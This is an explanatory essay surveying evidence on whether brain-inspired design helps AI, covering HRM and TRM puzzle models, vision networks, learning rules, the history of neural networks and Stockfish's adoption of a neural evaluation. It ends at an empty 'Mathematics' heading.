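*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HRM, a small network for solving puzzles that is based on the way the cortex is organised. Higher areas of the cortex handle more abstract information than lower ones, and their activity changes more slowly. Signals pass back and forth between the higher and lower areas many times. HRM imitates this with two transformers, a slow one meant for planning and a fast one meant for details.

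The fast module updates its state twice, and then the slow module updates once. After two such cycles, the program reads an answer from the slow module. It repeats this process for up to 16 rounds, each starting from the states that the previous round reached. During training, it compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the weights.

HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test that involves working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. OpenAI's much larger language model o3-mini scored 34.5%. The result attracted a lot of attention because HRM had only 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 tasks. But the developers had not removed the brain-inspired parts one at a time, so nobody could tell which of them mattered.

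ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran that experiment in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The researchers first confirmed that HRM performed well for its size, scoring 32% on a hidden set of puzzles. They then replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. With only one round, the two performed equally well. HRM does more computing per round than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

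The rounds made a far bigger difference. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using more rounds during training. With only one round allowed at test time, a model trained with up to 16 rounds still beat one trained with a single round by more than 15 points.

The score therefore came mainly from repeatedly correcting a draft answer. This process could also be called brain-like, since Wang and colleagues connected it with feedback loops in the cortex, but ARC Prize points out that it closely resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that also applies the same layers repeatedly. Repeated correction became common enough that ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop".

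HRM's small size is also a little misleading. It trains on each puzzle's worked examples beforehand, rather than receiving them with the grid it has to solve, and learns a separate list of numbers, a kind of label, for every version of every puzzle. According to *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), these labels contain about 449 million adjustable numbers on top of the 27 million weights. Without further training, HRM can't attempt a puzzle it has no label for. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the test puzzles, leaving out 560 other tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. Most of its ability therefore came from fitting those particular puzzles, which is very different from how a person approaches a new one.

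### Dropping the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, argued that HRM's biological justification made it hard to see why the design worked, and proposed a simpler explanation in which the slow state is the current draft of the answer and the fast state is scratch work. On a Sudoku, for example, one can decode the slow state into a filled-in grid, but the fast state doesn't correspond to a solution. A program needs both, because without the scratch work it would have no record of how it reached the draft.

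The resulting Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, uses one two-layer network for both jobs. It has 5 to 7 million weights on most of the tests and beat HRM on all four. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 44.6%, and on difficult mazes 85.3%, compared with HRM's 74.5%. The largest gain was on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus with only 1,000 puzzles for training. Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed TRM one feature at a time:

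| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for draft and scratch work | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Error corrections reach only the last two updates | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The next-to-last row concerns a feature that HRM's developers had defended partly on biological grounds. Programmers normally train a network that repeats its steps by recording every step and tracing the error back through them all. The brain is unlikely to do this, so HRM traced the error through only the last update of each module, which also saves memory. TRM traces the error through a full cycle of seven updates, and that one change raised the score by 31 percentage points. The more biologically plausible shortcut was apparently HRM's main weakness on this test.

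Like HRM, TRM depends on its puzzle labels. It also benefits from voting, and neither feature has anything to do with the brain. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM solved nothing when given a blank or random label. Taking a vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, instead of using a single answer, added almost 11 points to its score.

### What later versions kept

Several experiments in 2026 separated the parts of HRM more carefully. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM on Sudoku with transformers of broadly similar size. A transformer that ran once got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. Another, which refined a single state over 16 steps, solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

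The researchers also interfered with HRM's two states as it worked. On Sudoku, freezing the slow state early lowered the share of correct cells by 9 points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect, which fits the idea that the slow state holds the solution. In mazes, by contrast, inserting a fast state from another maze lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points from the fifth step onwards, while inserting a slow state from another maze made little difference until the final step. The module named the planner evidently doesn't always do the planning.

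*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two levels need separate weights. With the same total number of weights, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by simple rules. Shared weights did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. The best model in the study used shared weights and solved 98.4% of the Sudokus. This is evidence against separate modules, but the model still updated one state more often than the other, so the study leaves open whether different speeds are useful.

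Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found that they are. Their model has only one state, a long list of numbers, and every update mixes the network's new output into it:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × new output

The rate a is different for each number in the list. If a is 1, the new output replaces the old value. If a is 1/49, the old value fades slowly, and after 30 more updates 54% of an earlier contribution is still there. With a rate of 1/7, only 1% would be left. The model's answer comes from the slower half of the list, so a hasty guess can't immediately become the answer.

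This model solved 91.2% of the Sudokus at the end of training. It solved 81.9% with the same rate of 1/7 for every number, and 55.0% with no averaging. Averaging at a single rate therefore added about 27 points, and varying the rates added about 9 more. These figures come from two training runs per version, but the gaps between versions are much larger than the differences between runs. On ARC-AGI-1, the model reached 50.0%.

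This is a point in favour of HRM's original inspiration, since its developers took the idea of processing at several speeds partly from the brain. The averaging also resembles how a nerve cell's voltage leaks away between inputs. However, Glass and colleagues explain the benefit without biology, arguing that slow averages make it harder for the network to memorise its training puzzles. Engineers had used similar averages in recurrent networks since at least 2007.

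### From puzzles to language

HRM's developers have since applied the design to language, with better results for the two-module structure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a language model with a billion weights for about $1,500. They compared it with other designs that used practically the same amount of computing for training. One of the tests was DROP, which asks questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic:

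| Design | Weights | Score on DROP |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 1 billion | 82.2% |
| RINS, another design that repeats layers | 1 billion | 79.9% |
| Ordinary transformer, deep version | 3 billion | 77.0% |
| Transformer with simple repetition | 1 billion | 76.2% |
| Ordinary transformer | 1 billion | 75.3% |

Repetition alone added less than one point here, so it can't explain the advantage of the two-speed design. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, HRM scored 84.5%, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary transformer of the same size. Sharing weights between the modules, as TRM does, also worked less well than it had on puzzles. A shared version with 0.6 billion weights needed twice as much computation to reach about the same scores, and a larger one was unstable in training.

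This is the best evidence so far that a wiring scheme inspired by the cortex can improve a language model, but it comes from the company that invented the design, and the models are tiny by current standards. Two other changes helped more than the architecture did. The researchers trained the models only on answers to questions, rather than on all the text, and let them read each question in both directions. These changes raised the ordinary transformer's score on GSM8K from 48.4% to 75.1%. Switching to HRM then added 9.5 points.

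### Wiring for vision

Convolutional networks are a longer-running test of brain-inspired wiring. Each unit responds to a small patch of the image, as cells in the early visual cortex do. The network also reuses the same weights at every position, so once it learns to detect an edge in one place, it can detect it anywhere. Only the response to small patches is biologically realistic, because the brain can't copy synapses from one position to another.

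A vision transformer has much less of this structure built in. It cuts the image into patches and compares each patch with all the others, so it has to learn from training images that neighbouring patches are usually related. If the cortex's local wiring is essential for good vision, transformers should lag behind networks that have it built in, however much data they train on. The gap should shrink with more data if the wiring only reduces how much a network has to learn.

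The early evidence supported the second possibility. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer and compared it with convolutional networks after training both on about 300 million images. The transformers reached the same accuracy with a quarter to half as much computing. Hybrids that put a convolutional network in front of a transformer were slightly better than pure transformers when computing was limited, but the advantage disappeared in larger models.

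The convolutional networks in that comparison were of an older type. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised the design and found that it did as well as or better than transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, went further and trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what a photograph shows, and compared them with published results for transformers:

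| Network | Type | Training time (processor core hours) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With the same amount of computing, the two designs perform almost equally well. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the transformers had trained on a slightly smaller collection of images, Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' training times, and the convolutional network was designed for the processors used in the comparison. These flaws probably don't hide a large difference. Smith and colleagues concluded that computing and data matter most, as long as the design is sensible.

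A smaller experiment with closely matched training supports them. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) measured how well networks capture the geometry of hands in photographs. A convolutional network explained 40.5% of the variation and a larger transformer 37.9% when both were trained on the same labelled images. More training images raised the convolutional network's figure to 45.5%. Transformers trained in other ways, such as by matching pictures with captions, reached about 55%. The training method therefore mattered more than whether the network was convolutional or a transformer.

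Local wiring can still reduce computation. In *DiCo*, Ai, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that in transformers that generate images, each image patch mostly drew on nearby patches. These transformers had learned from data roughly the local wiring that a convolutional network has from the start. Replacing the attention steps with convolutions made the pictures worse, because many of the network's channels became inactive. After the researchers added a small mechanism to activate more channels and changed the overall layout, the convolutional version produced slightly better pictures with 26% less arithmetic and ran 2.7 times as fast. Because they changed several things at once, these gains can't all be attributed to convolution.

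### A copy of the visual cortex

VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, copies the visual cortex much more literally. Its front end models the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and feeds into an ordinary convolutional network. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the front end as a fixed bank of filters that respond to stripes of different widths and orientations. The designers drew the filters' settings at random from the ranges that physiologists had measured in real cells, instead of training them. Half of the 512 channels imitate V1's simple cells, and half imitate its complex cells, which are less sensitive to a stripe's exact position. The front end also adds random noise similar to that of nerve cells.

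An attacker can make an ordinary network mistake one object for another by changing the image in ways people hardly notice. Adding the V1 front end made networks considerably more robust to these changes, according to *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey of such methods. Because the researchers could compare the same kind of network with and without the front end, this is fairly direct evidence that copying a piece of biology can help.

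The survey reports that removing the front end's filters for fine stripes made the network more robust to blurred images but less robust to deliberate attacks. Later researchers therefore combined several V1 models, each suited to a different kind of disturbance. Others trained a network simultaneously on labelled photographs and recordings from a macaque's visual cortex, and found that it gave more weight to the important parts of an image.

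*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) supports the view that the front end has to match V1 closely, rather than just use a similar set of filters. The 2024 study added a model of the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex, and this also improved robustness. Both studies used Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are only 64 pixels wide, so they don't show how much the biological detail would add to a very large network with far more varied training data.

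A network can also keep getting closer to human performance without working more like a brain. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared more than 600 vision networks with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains and with how people recognise objects. As networks and datasets grew, the networks' behaviour kept becoming more like people's. Their internal activity became more like the brain's at first, but then the resemblance stopped increasing.

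### Learning rules

All the networks above learn by backpropagation. Most neuroscientists doubt that brains use its standard form, because it needs exact copies of the forward connections to carry errors back, and nerve fibres carry signals in only one direction. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several learning rules that brains could more plausibly use. One of them, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random connections. Many of these rules did well on handwritten digits but much worse than backpropagation on photographs, especially on the large ImageNet dataset.

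Predictive coding has since made more progress. In this method, each layer tries to predict the activity of the next, and each connection changes according to the prediction error nearby, so training needs no separate backward pass. Earlier versions lost accuracy as researchers added layers. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive-coding networks with more than 100 layers and got competitive results on simple image classification. That removes one obstacle to larger networks, though training a leading language model would be much harder.

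In the puzzle experiments, tracing errors further back isn't always better. Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied how far the error travelled in a network that had to fill in missing arithmetic signs. Their best setting traced the error through only half of the slow cycles and solved 71% of the problems whose answers lay outside the range used in training. Another setting traced it through the same number of updates, arranged differently, and solved only 18% of those problems, even though it was nearly perfect on familiar ones. A brain that can't trace errors very far may therefore lose less than the comparison between HRM and TRM suggests. But even the limited version used backpropagation within each update, so the experiment doesn't show that a fully biological rule would work.

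### Spikes and replay

Spiking networks signal with brief pulses, as nerve cells do, instead of continuous values. SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025, is one of the largest spiking language models. Its developers built it by converting an existing transformer with about 7 billion weights and continuing its training. They reported that it was about as accurate as open transformers and started answering very long inputs more than a hundred times faster.

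SpikingBrain also replaces the transformer's attention with a form that needs less computation and handles long texts faster with or without spikes, so the speed-up doesn't show that spikes are better. The main potential benefit of the spikes is lower energy use. About 69% of the possible signals were zero, and a suitable neuromorphic chip could skip them. But the model ran on ordinary graphics chips, so the energy saving was estimated from the number of operations rather than measured. SpikingBrain suggests that a language model can use spikes without losing much accuracy, but it gives no reason to think that spikes make a model more intelligent.

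Artificial neural networks tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones, while the brain seems to protect its memories partly by replaying earlier patterns of activity, often during sleep. In 2020, Gido van de Ven and colleagues built a network that generates approximate versions of its past activity and practises on them. On a standard image test, it outperformed other methods that store no old data. Most computers may not need the brain's solution, because they can usually keep the old examples and mix them into later training. Generating memories is most useful when privacy rules or limited storage prevent this.

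### When a network resembles the brain by design

Researchers sometimes instead train a network on a task, find brain-like activity inside it and conclude that the task requires the brain's solution. Grid cells are the best-known example. Each of these cells fires at regularly spaced places as a rat explores a room, and those places form a pattern of triangles across the floor. In 2018, two groups trained networks to keep track of their position and reported that similar patterns appeared without anyone building them in.

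Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2022. They trained many such networks with different settings and found that most learned to track position without developing grid patterns. The patterns depended on particular design choices, especially the form in which the network had to report its position during training.

The same caution applies to designs that start from biology. HRM's modules were called a planner and a worker before anyone checked what they did, and in mazes they turned out to do something else. A brain-inspired network that performs well is evidence for the biological idea only if a similar network without the brain-like feature performs worse.

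### Which kinds of likeness helped

By that standard, some brain-like features have helped. VOneNet's V1 front end made image recognition more robust, and processing at several speeds improved puzzle solving and probably language modelling. Local wiring helped vision networks most when computing was limited. The useful part of each feature was fairly general, except perhaps in VOneNet, where close agreement with real cells seems to matter. More specific claims often failed in controlled tests. Separate modules for planning and detail added little on puzzles, and a learning shortcut chosen partly for its biological realism greatly reduced accuracy on Sudoku.

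These results count against the idea that AI needs a close copy of the brain, since networks without the brain-like feature usually remained competitive and sometimes did better. They leave open whether AI needs something like a neural network, because almost every baseline was a neural network that learned by adjusting its connections.

Advocates of copying the brain more closely could reply that brain-like features only work well together. Spikes may be pointless on a graphics chip but valuable on hardware that sits idle between spikes, and a local learning rule may need a kind of wiring that nobody has tried. Experiments that change one feature at a time would miss such combinations. This reply is reasonable, but its advocates need to show a combination that beats a well-tuned ordinary network given the same resources.

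## Where the ideas behind working AI systems came from

If brain-like features help only in combination, the history of AI is a reasonable place to look for evidence, because engineers have combined ideas from many sources for about eighty years. But it is a far less careful test than a controlled experiment. A list of successes can show that an idea from neuroscience was useful, but not that it was necessary, since someone might have reached the same method through mathematics.

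Such a list also can't show how often borrowing from the brain works. The blog post *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) points out that people rarely hear about brain-inspired ideas that failed, and estimates that hundreds failed for every one that worked. That number is a guess, and people rarely hear about failed ideas from mathematics either. It is more informative to look at what the inventors of each successful component took from the brain, and whether that made it work.

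### Ideas from brains and behaviour

In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and his colleague Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a unit that turns on when enough of its inputs are on. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both of them, and "or" if it needs only one. According to Piccinini (2004), biophysicists were already modelling networks of nerve cells mathematically, and McCulloch and Pitts added logic and Turing's concept of computation. Neurobiologists largely ignored the theory. The founders of AI took it up, and its simplicity made it useful even though it was an inaccurate model of the brain. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the framework is "complete rubbish", because real nervous systems are wired quite differently.

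Digital computers also drew on McCulloch and Pitts's work. The mathematician John von Neumann used their notation for circuits in his 1945 design for an electronic computer, and The Brains Blog reports that Turing was using it by 1946. Their paper was the only work von Neumann cited in 49 pages, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. This history does not mean that computer programs, such as spreadsheets, have to resemble a brain.

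In 1948, Turing described networks of randomly connected on-off units. A trainer would organise a network by setting switches that enabled some connections and disabled others. Copeland and Proudfoot explain in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (1996) that Turing had no algorithm for setting the switches. As he defined them, the networks apparently couldn't even compute "one or the other but not both", though a small change fixes this. His report wasn't published until 1968, and later pioneers of neural networks seem to have worked without knowing about it.

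The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt gave his perceptron a training rule in the late 1950s. The rule raises the weights of a unit's active inputs if the unit should have fired but didn't, and lowers them if it fired when it shouldn't have. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already simulated a network with a similar rule in 1954.

Convolutional networks are the standard example of an AI design that drew on neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that each respond to a small part of the visual field. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a layered network modelled on their findings, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits.

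Convolutional networks took their local, layered arrangement from the cortex, but their shared weights amount to an assumption that all the cells in a layer are identical. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, went back to Hubel and Wiesel's original recordings, which showed that the cells differed in shape and responded to areas ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across. (A fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees.) The assumption is false for the cortex, but it makes the network practical. On an image 100 pixels wide and high, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels fits in 9,216 positions. With separate weights for each position, a single type of detector would need 230,400 weights, while a shared set needs only 25.

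Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has roots in psychology. Its central method is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The program learns from changes in its own predictions:

error = reward + next prediction − current prediction

Suppose a backgammon program rates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 70% one move later. There is no reward yet, so the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The program raises its rating of the earlier position without waiting for the game to end.

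Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, trace temporal-difference learning to experiments on animals. A dog that has learned that a bell means food will come to respond to a light that precedes the bell, even if food never directly follows the light. Temporal-difference learning explains this because the light predicts something that predicts food. Gershman thinks the inspiration was weaker than this suggests. Sutton and Barto wrote about largely the same experiments in 1981 and 1990, but they used temporal-difference learning only in the later work, having found it in between by clarifying the engineering problem. If the animal data had pointed clearly to the algorithm, they could have found it in 1981. The field also has deep roots in control theory, according to *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and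 Human Cognition*.

Neuroscience later gained from the exchange. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys. The cells fired in response to an unexpected reward. Once the monkey had learned what signal came before the reward, they fired in response to the signal instead, and fell briefly silent if the reward then failed to arrive. The error in the equation behaves the same way, and neuroscientists could recognise the pattern because the equation already existed. Gershman argues that ideas have mostly flowed in this direction, from AI and mathematics to the study of the brain.

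Hassabis and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, also list smaller ideas that AI took from neuroscience. The randomness of nerve cells inspired dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network can't depend on any one of them. DeepMind's program for Atari video games stored past experiences and trained on them again, an idea from theories of how the hippocampus replays memories. DeepMind built the program, so its researchers knew where the idea came from, but they also had an interest in showing that their approach worked.

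### Ideas from mathematics and engineering

Backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus to calculate how each weight affects the final error. Who invented it depends partly on how it is defined. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* credits it jointly to psychologists and computer scientists. Psychologists did much to make it popular in the 1980s, but they didn't find it by observing nerve cells.

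Two other components made very deep networks trainable. Residual connections, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2015, add a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. The error signal can pass back through the addition without fading, which allowed networks of more than a hundred layers. Normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard average and spread. For example, 10, 20 and 30 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Cells in the visual cortex do something similar when they scale their responses to the activity around them. Hassabis and colleagues count this among the features that vision networks took from the brain, but batch normalisation, the form that became popular after 2015, was designed to make training faster and more stable.

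The transformer's origin is the most disputed, because its central operation is called attention. To interpret "it" in a sentence, the network multiplies a list of numbers for "it" by a list for each of the other words. The larger the product, the more that word contributes to the result. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) says that brain research "loosely inspired" attention in networks. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) goes further and includes attention among the insights that engineers extracted from specific findings in neuroscience.

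The essay in The Transmitter argues against this, because attention in the brain favours some information over the rest according to expectations or goals, while a transformer calculates how strongly every pair of words is related. The transformer does this by multiplying two patterns of activity together, which is awkward to do with neurons. Hassabis and colleagues describe earlier work that does owe something to the brain, in which programs took "glimpses" of an image one part at a time, as the eye does. Similar mechanisms then helped translation programs pick out the relevant words of a sentence. The earlier wording, "loosely inspired", is therefore fair, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger version from 2026. Zador and colleagues also write that industry scaled up the major designs but didn't originate them, although a team at Google introduced the transformer in 2017.

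### Rivals without neural networks

Symbolic AI, the leading approach for several decades, used rules that people wrote by hand, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". It drew on the idea that human thinking consists of manipulating symbols, rather than on how nerve cells work. Its programs handled logic well but failed in situations their rules didn't cover. Some critics of neural networks argued that certain problems, such as finding the shortest route on an underground map, required symbols. By 2016, a DeepMind network with a separate memory had learned to find such routes from examples. Symbolic programs are still standard for work with exact rules, such as checking a formal proof.

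Statistical methods were stronger rivals. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton recalls a speech recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Programs that estimated from recordings how likely one sound was to follow another beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Such methods dominated for decades, until deep neural networks overtook them.

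Support vector machines, which came from statistics, outperformed neural networks on many tasks in the 1990s and 2000s. Given two groups of examples, such as spam and ordinary emails, the method finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training reliably reaches the best boundary, whereas a neural network can settle on mediocre weights. But standard versions compare examples in pairs, and a million examples make about 500 billion pairs. For images, people also had to choose which features the program should measure. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a convolutional network failed to name the object within five guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, which used hand-designed features.

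Today's leading general-purpose AI systems are all built around neural networks, and no system without them comes close to their range. In narrower fields, other approaches competed with neural networks for much longer.

### Chess with and without a network

Chess offers the clearest comparison, because the same program has run with and without a neural network. A chess program searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions it reaches, for example by counting a bishop as about three pawns. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search with special hardware and used little learning.

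Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, later did the same on ordinary computers, using an evaluation that experts wrote by hand and tuned in test games. In January 2020, when Stockfish still contained no neural network, its developers estimated that it could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It used a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions. In a 100-game match with Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined far fewer positions per second. On the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, that score corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. By January 2020, Stockfish was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost. Points gained against one opponent don't transfer exactly to another, but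 Stockfish, still using hand-written evaluation, may well have caught up with the AlphaZero of 2017.

Then Stockfish's developers tried replacing the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network while keeping the search. The design came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. The network's first layer adds up a set of weights for each piece on its square. After a typical move, the program only has to subtract the weights for the old square and add those for the new one, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor.

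Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that, in results from August 2020, the network version played 60,000 fast games against the hand-written version, winning 24,193, losing 8,543 and drawing the rest. This was a gain of 92.8 Elo points, with a margin of error of 2.1. In 40,000 slower games on more processor threads, the gain was 89.5 points. The network version was stronger even though it could examine only about half as many positions per second, according to SamCopeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

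The initial gain was only slightly more than a normal year's progress, since Stockfish improved by about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021. But by August 2023, when the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, the network's lead over it had grown to about 250 points, according to Stockfish's documentation as quoted on Lichess. With that lead, the stronger side scores about 81%. The current version, Stockfish 19, regularly wins engine championships. Its developers train it on hundreds of billions of positions scored with Leela, another neural network chess program.

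A machine can therefore far surpass people at chess without a neural network, and adding one can still help a great deal. Even with the network, Stockfish isn't much like a human player, because it still examines tens of millions of positions per second.

### Aircraft and birds

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that what people want from AI is so close to human abilities that only a machine with a brain-like structure could provide it. He was answering the common objection that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. He replied that a plane flies faster and carries more than a bird, but can't dive into the water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse.

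This would be a good reply if the goal were an artificial person. It is weaker for superintelligence, since a plane that can't catch fish still crosses the Atlantic faster than any bird. Language models have also weakened Zador's argument since 2019, because they learned to converse, which is among the most distinctively human abilities, with a design that only loosely resembles the brain. His argument is more plausible for physical skills such as housework.

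Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the longer report on the workshop behind Zador's 2026 paper. They hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, partly because every agreed example of it has one. But before the first balloons, every creature that anyone had seen fly had wings, and flight turned out not to require them.

Aircraft engineers did learn from nature, so the comparison between planes and birds doesn't show that engineers can ignore it. Planes and birds both have wings that produce lift, and the Wright brothers learned about balance by watching how buzzards twist their wingtips. They copied that principle without copying the feathers, and they could test wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to the theory of flight, so nobody can be sure which features of the brain are essential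 to intelligence and which can be left out.

### Computing power against built-in knowledge

Sutton sees a pattern in the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then computing becomes cheaper, and a more general method that can use the extra computing power does far better. He names two such methods, search and learning.

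Stockfish's later history fits this well. One of the strongest chess programs, it still used hand-written chess knowledge more than two decades after Deep Blue, until a learned evaluation replaced it. Vision fits too. Sutton noted in 2019 that networks still had convolution built in, and transformers without it have since matched convolutional networks given similar amounts of computing. Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* describes a study in which general techniques for stabilising training helped more than techniques designed for reinforcement learning, the field being studied.

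However, Sutton objects to building in knowledge about chess, language or objects, which is different from making a system resemble the brain. A network that learns from experience is a general method in his sense, and he wants machines "that can discover like we can". His argument doesn't count against a learner that is loosely like a brain, but it does count against copying an adult brain, because its connections contain a lifetime of detailed knowledge of the kind he advises against building in.

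Zador and colleagues object that none of the major designs in AI emerged from scaling up an earlier one. They are right that no amount of computing would have turned a perceptron into a transformer. Sutton could answer that the transformer succeeded because it uses large amounts of computing so well. The two positions are compatible, because someone has to invent a design before anyone can test how well it works with more computing.

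### The published case for neuroscience

Hassabis and colleagues argue that designs capable of general intelligence are probably very rare among all possible designs, so engineers should study the one example they have, the brain. They also think the brain can confirm ideas from elsewhere. If an algorithm works poorly but the brain turns out to depend on it, engineers have a reason to keep working on it. Gershman considers a match between an algorithm and the brain a helpful clue that the algorithm is good, but neither necessary nor sufficient.

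Hassabis and colleagues call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". They want to draw on the brain's algorithms and general organisation, and regard its physical mechanisms as less relevant. These prominent advocates of neuroscience therefore agree with the sceptics that AI does not need to copy the brain closely.

They also expected neuroscience to become "increasingly indispensable". Their article appeared in July 2017, a month after Google's researchers released the transformer. In the article, they highlighted networks with separate memory modules, similar to theories of human working memory, as one direction, but today's leading language models grew out of the transformer. Engineers have since made rapid progress with relatively little new help from brain research, which weakens the argument that they need it to find rare designs.

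In 2022, Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build dams as a real one does. They expected most of the work towards general AI to be in matching animals' perception and movement, and the step from there to human-level intelligence to be considerably smaller. So far, AI has advanced much faster in language and programming than in physical work. That counts against the order they expected, but it supports their view that animals' everyday skills are the harder problem. In 2026, Zador and colleagues still put interaction with the physical world first among the gaps they think neuroscience can help to close.

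In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the machine-learning researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou describes a more modest role for neuroscience, in which it can suggest what to try but researchers usually need mathematics and engineering to work out how. This fits the record better, since convolution and reinforcement learning both developed in roughly this way.

### Hardware and money

Neural networks may owe part of their lead over other approaches to luck. Companies developed graphics chips for video games, and they happened to be good at the parallel multiplication that neural networks need. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 ran on two of them. Its success attracted money, which paid for chips designed for neural networks, and those led to further successes. Zador and colleagues put the industry's investment at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, nearly all of it in transformers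 on this kind of hardware. Other approaches might have done much better with the same support.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2012 network won before most of the money arrived. In chess, the network also replaced the hand-written evaluation on the ordinary processors that had run it for years, and volunteers adopted the network because it won more games. Luck with hardware is therefore unlikely to explain why every rival without a network fell behind.

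Loose inspiration from the brain has repeatedly helped engineers build AI, while close copying rarely has. Hardware could help explain the difference, because engineers have mostly tested both approaches on graphics chips, which suit loose inspiration but gain little from imitating the spikes neurons use to signal. These tests also used far more energy than a brain does. Gershman accepts that biology may be a useful guide to saving energy. When Harvard set up an institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested that its directors limit their computing to the wattage of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but they didn't take his advice.

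## What current AI systems can do, what they lack and what researchers expect

Current language models are the largest test so far of how much a digital machine can do with only a loose resemblance to the brain. As far as their developers have disclosed, they are transformers that run on digital chips and learn by backpropagation, and their weights normally stay fixed after training. None of the leading companies has reported using analog hardware, spiking neurons or circuits copied from a brain. However, these companies no longer publish full designs, so their models may have brain-inspired features that outsiders don't know about.

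### Mathematics

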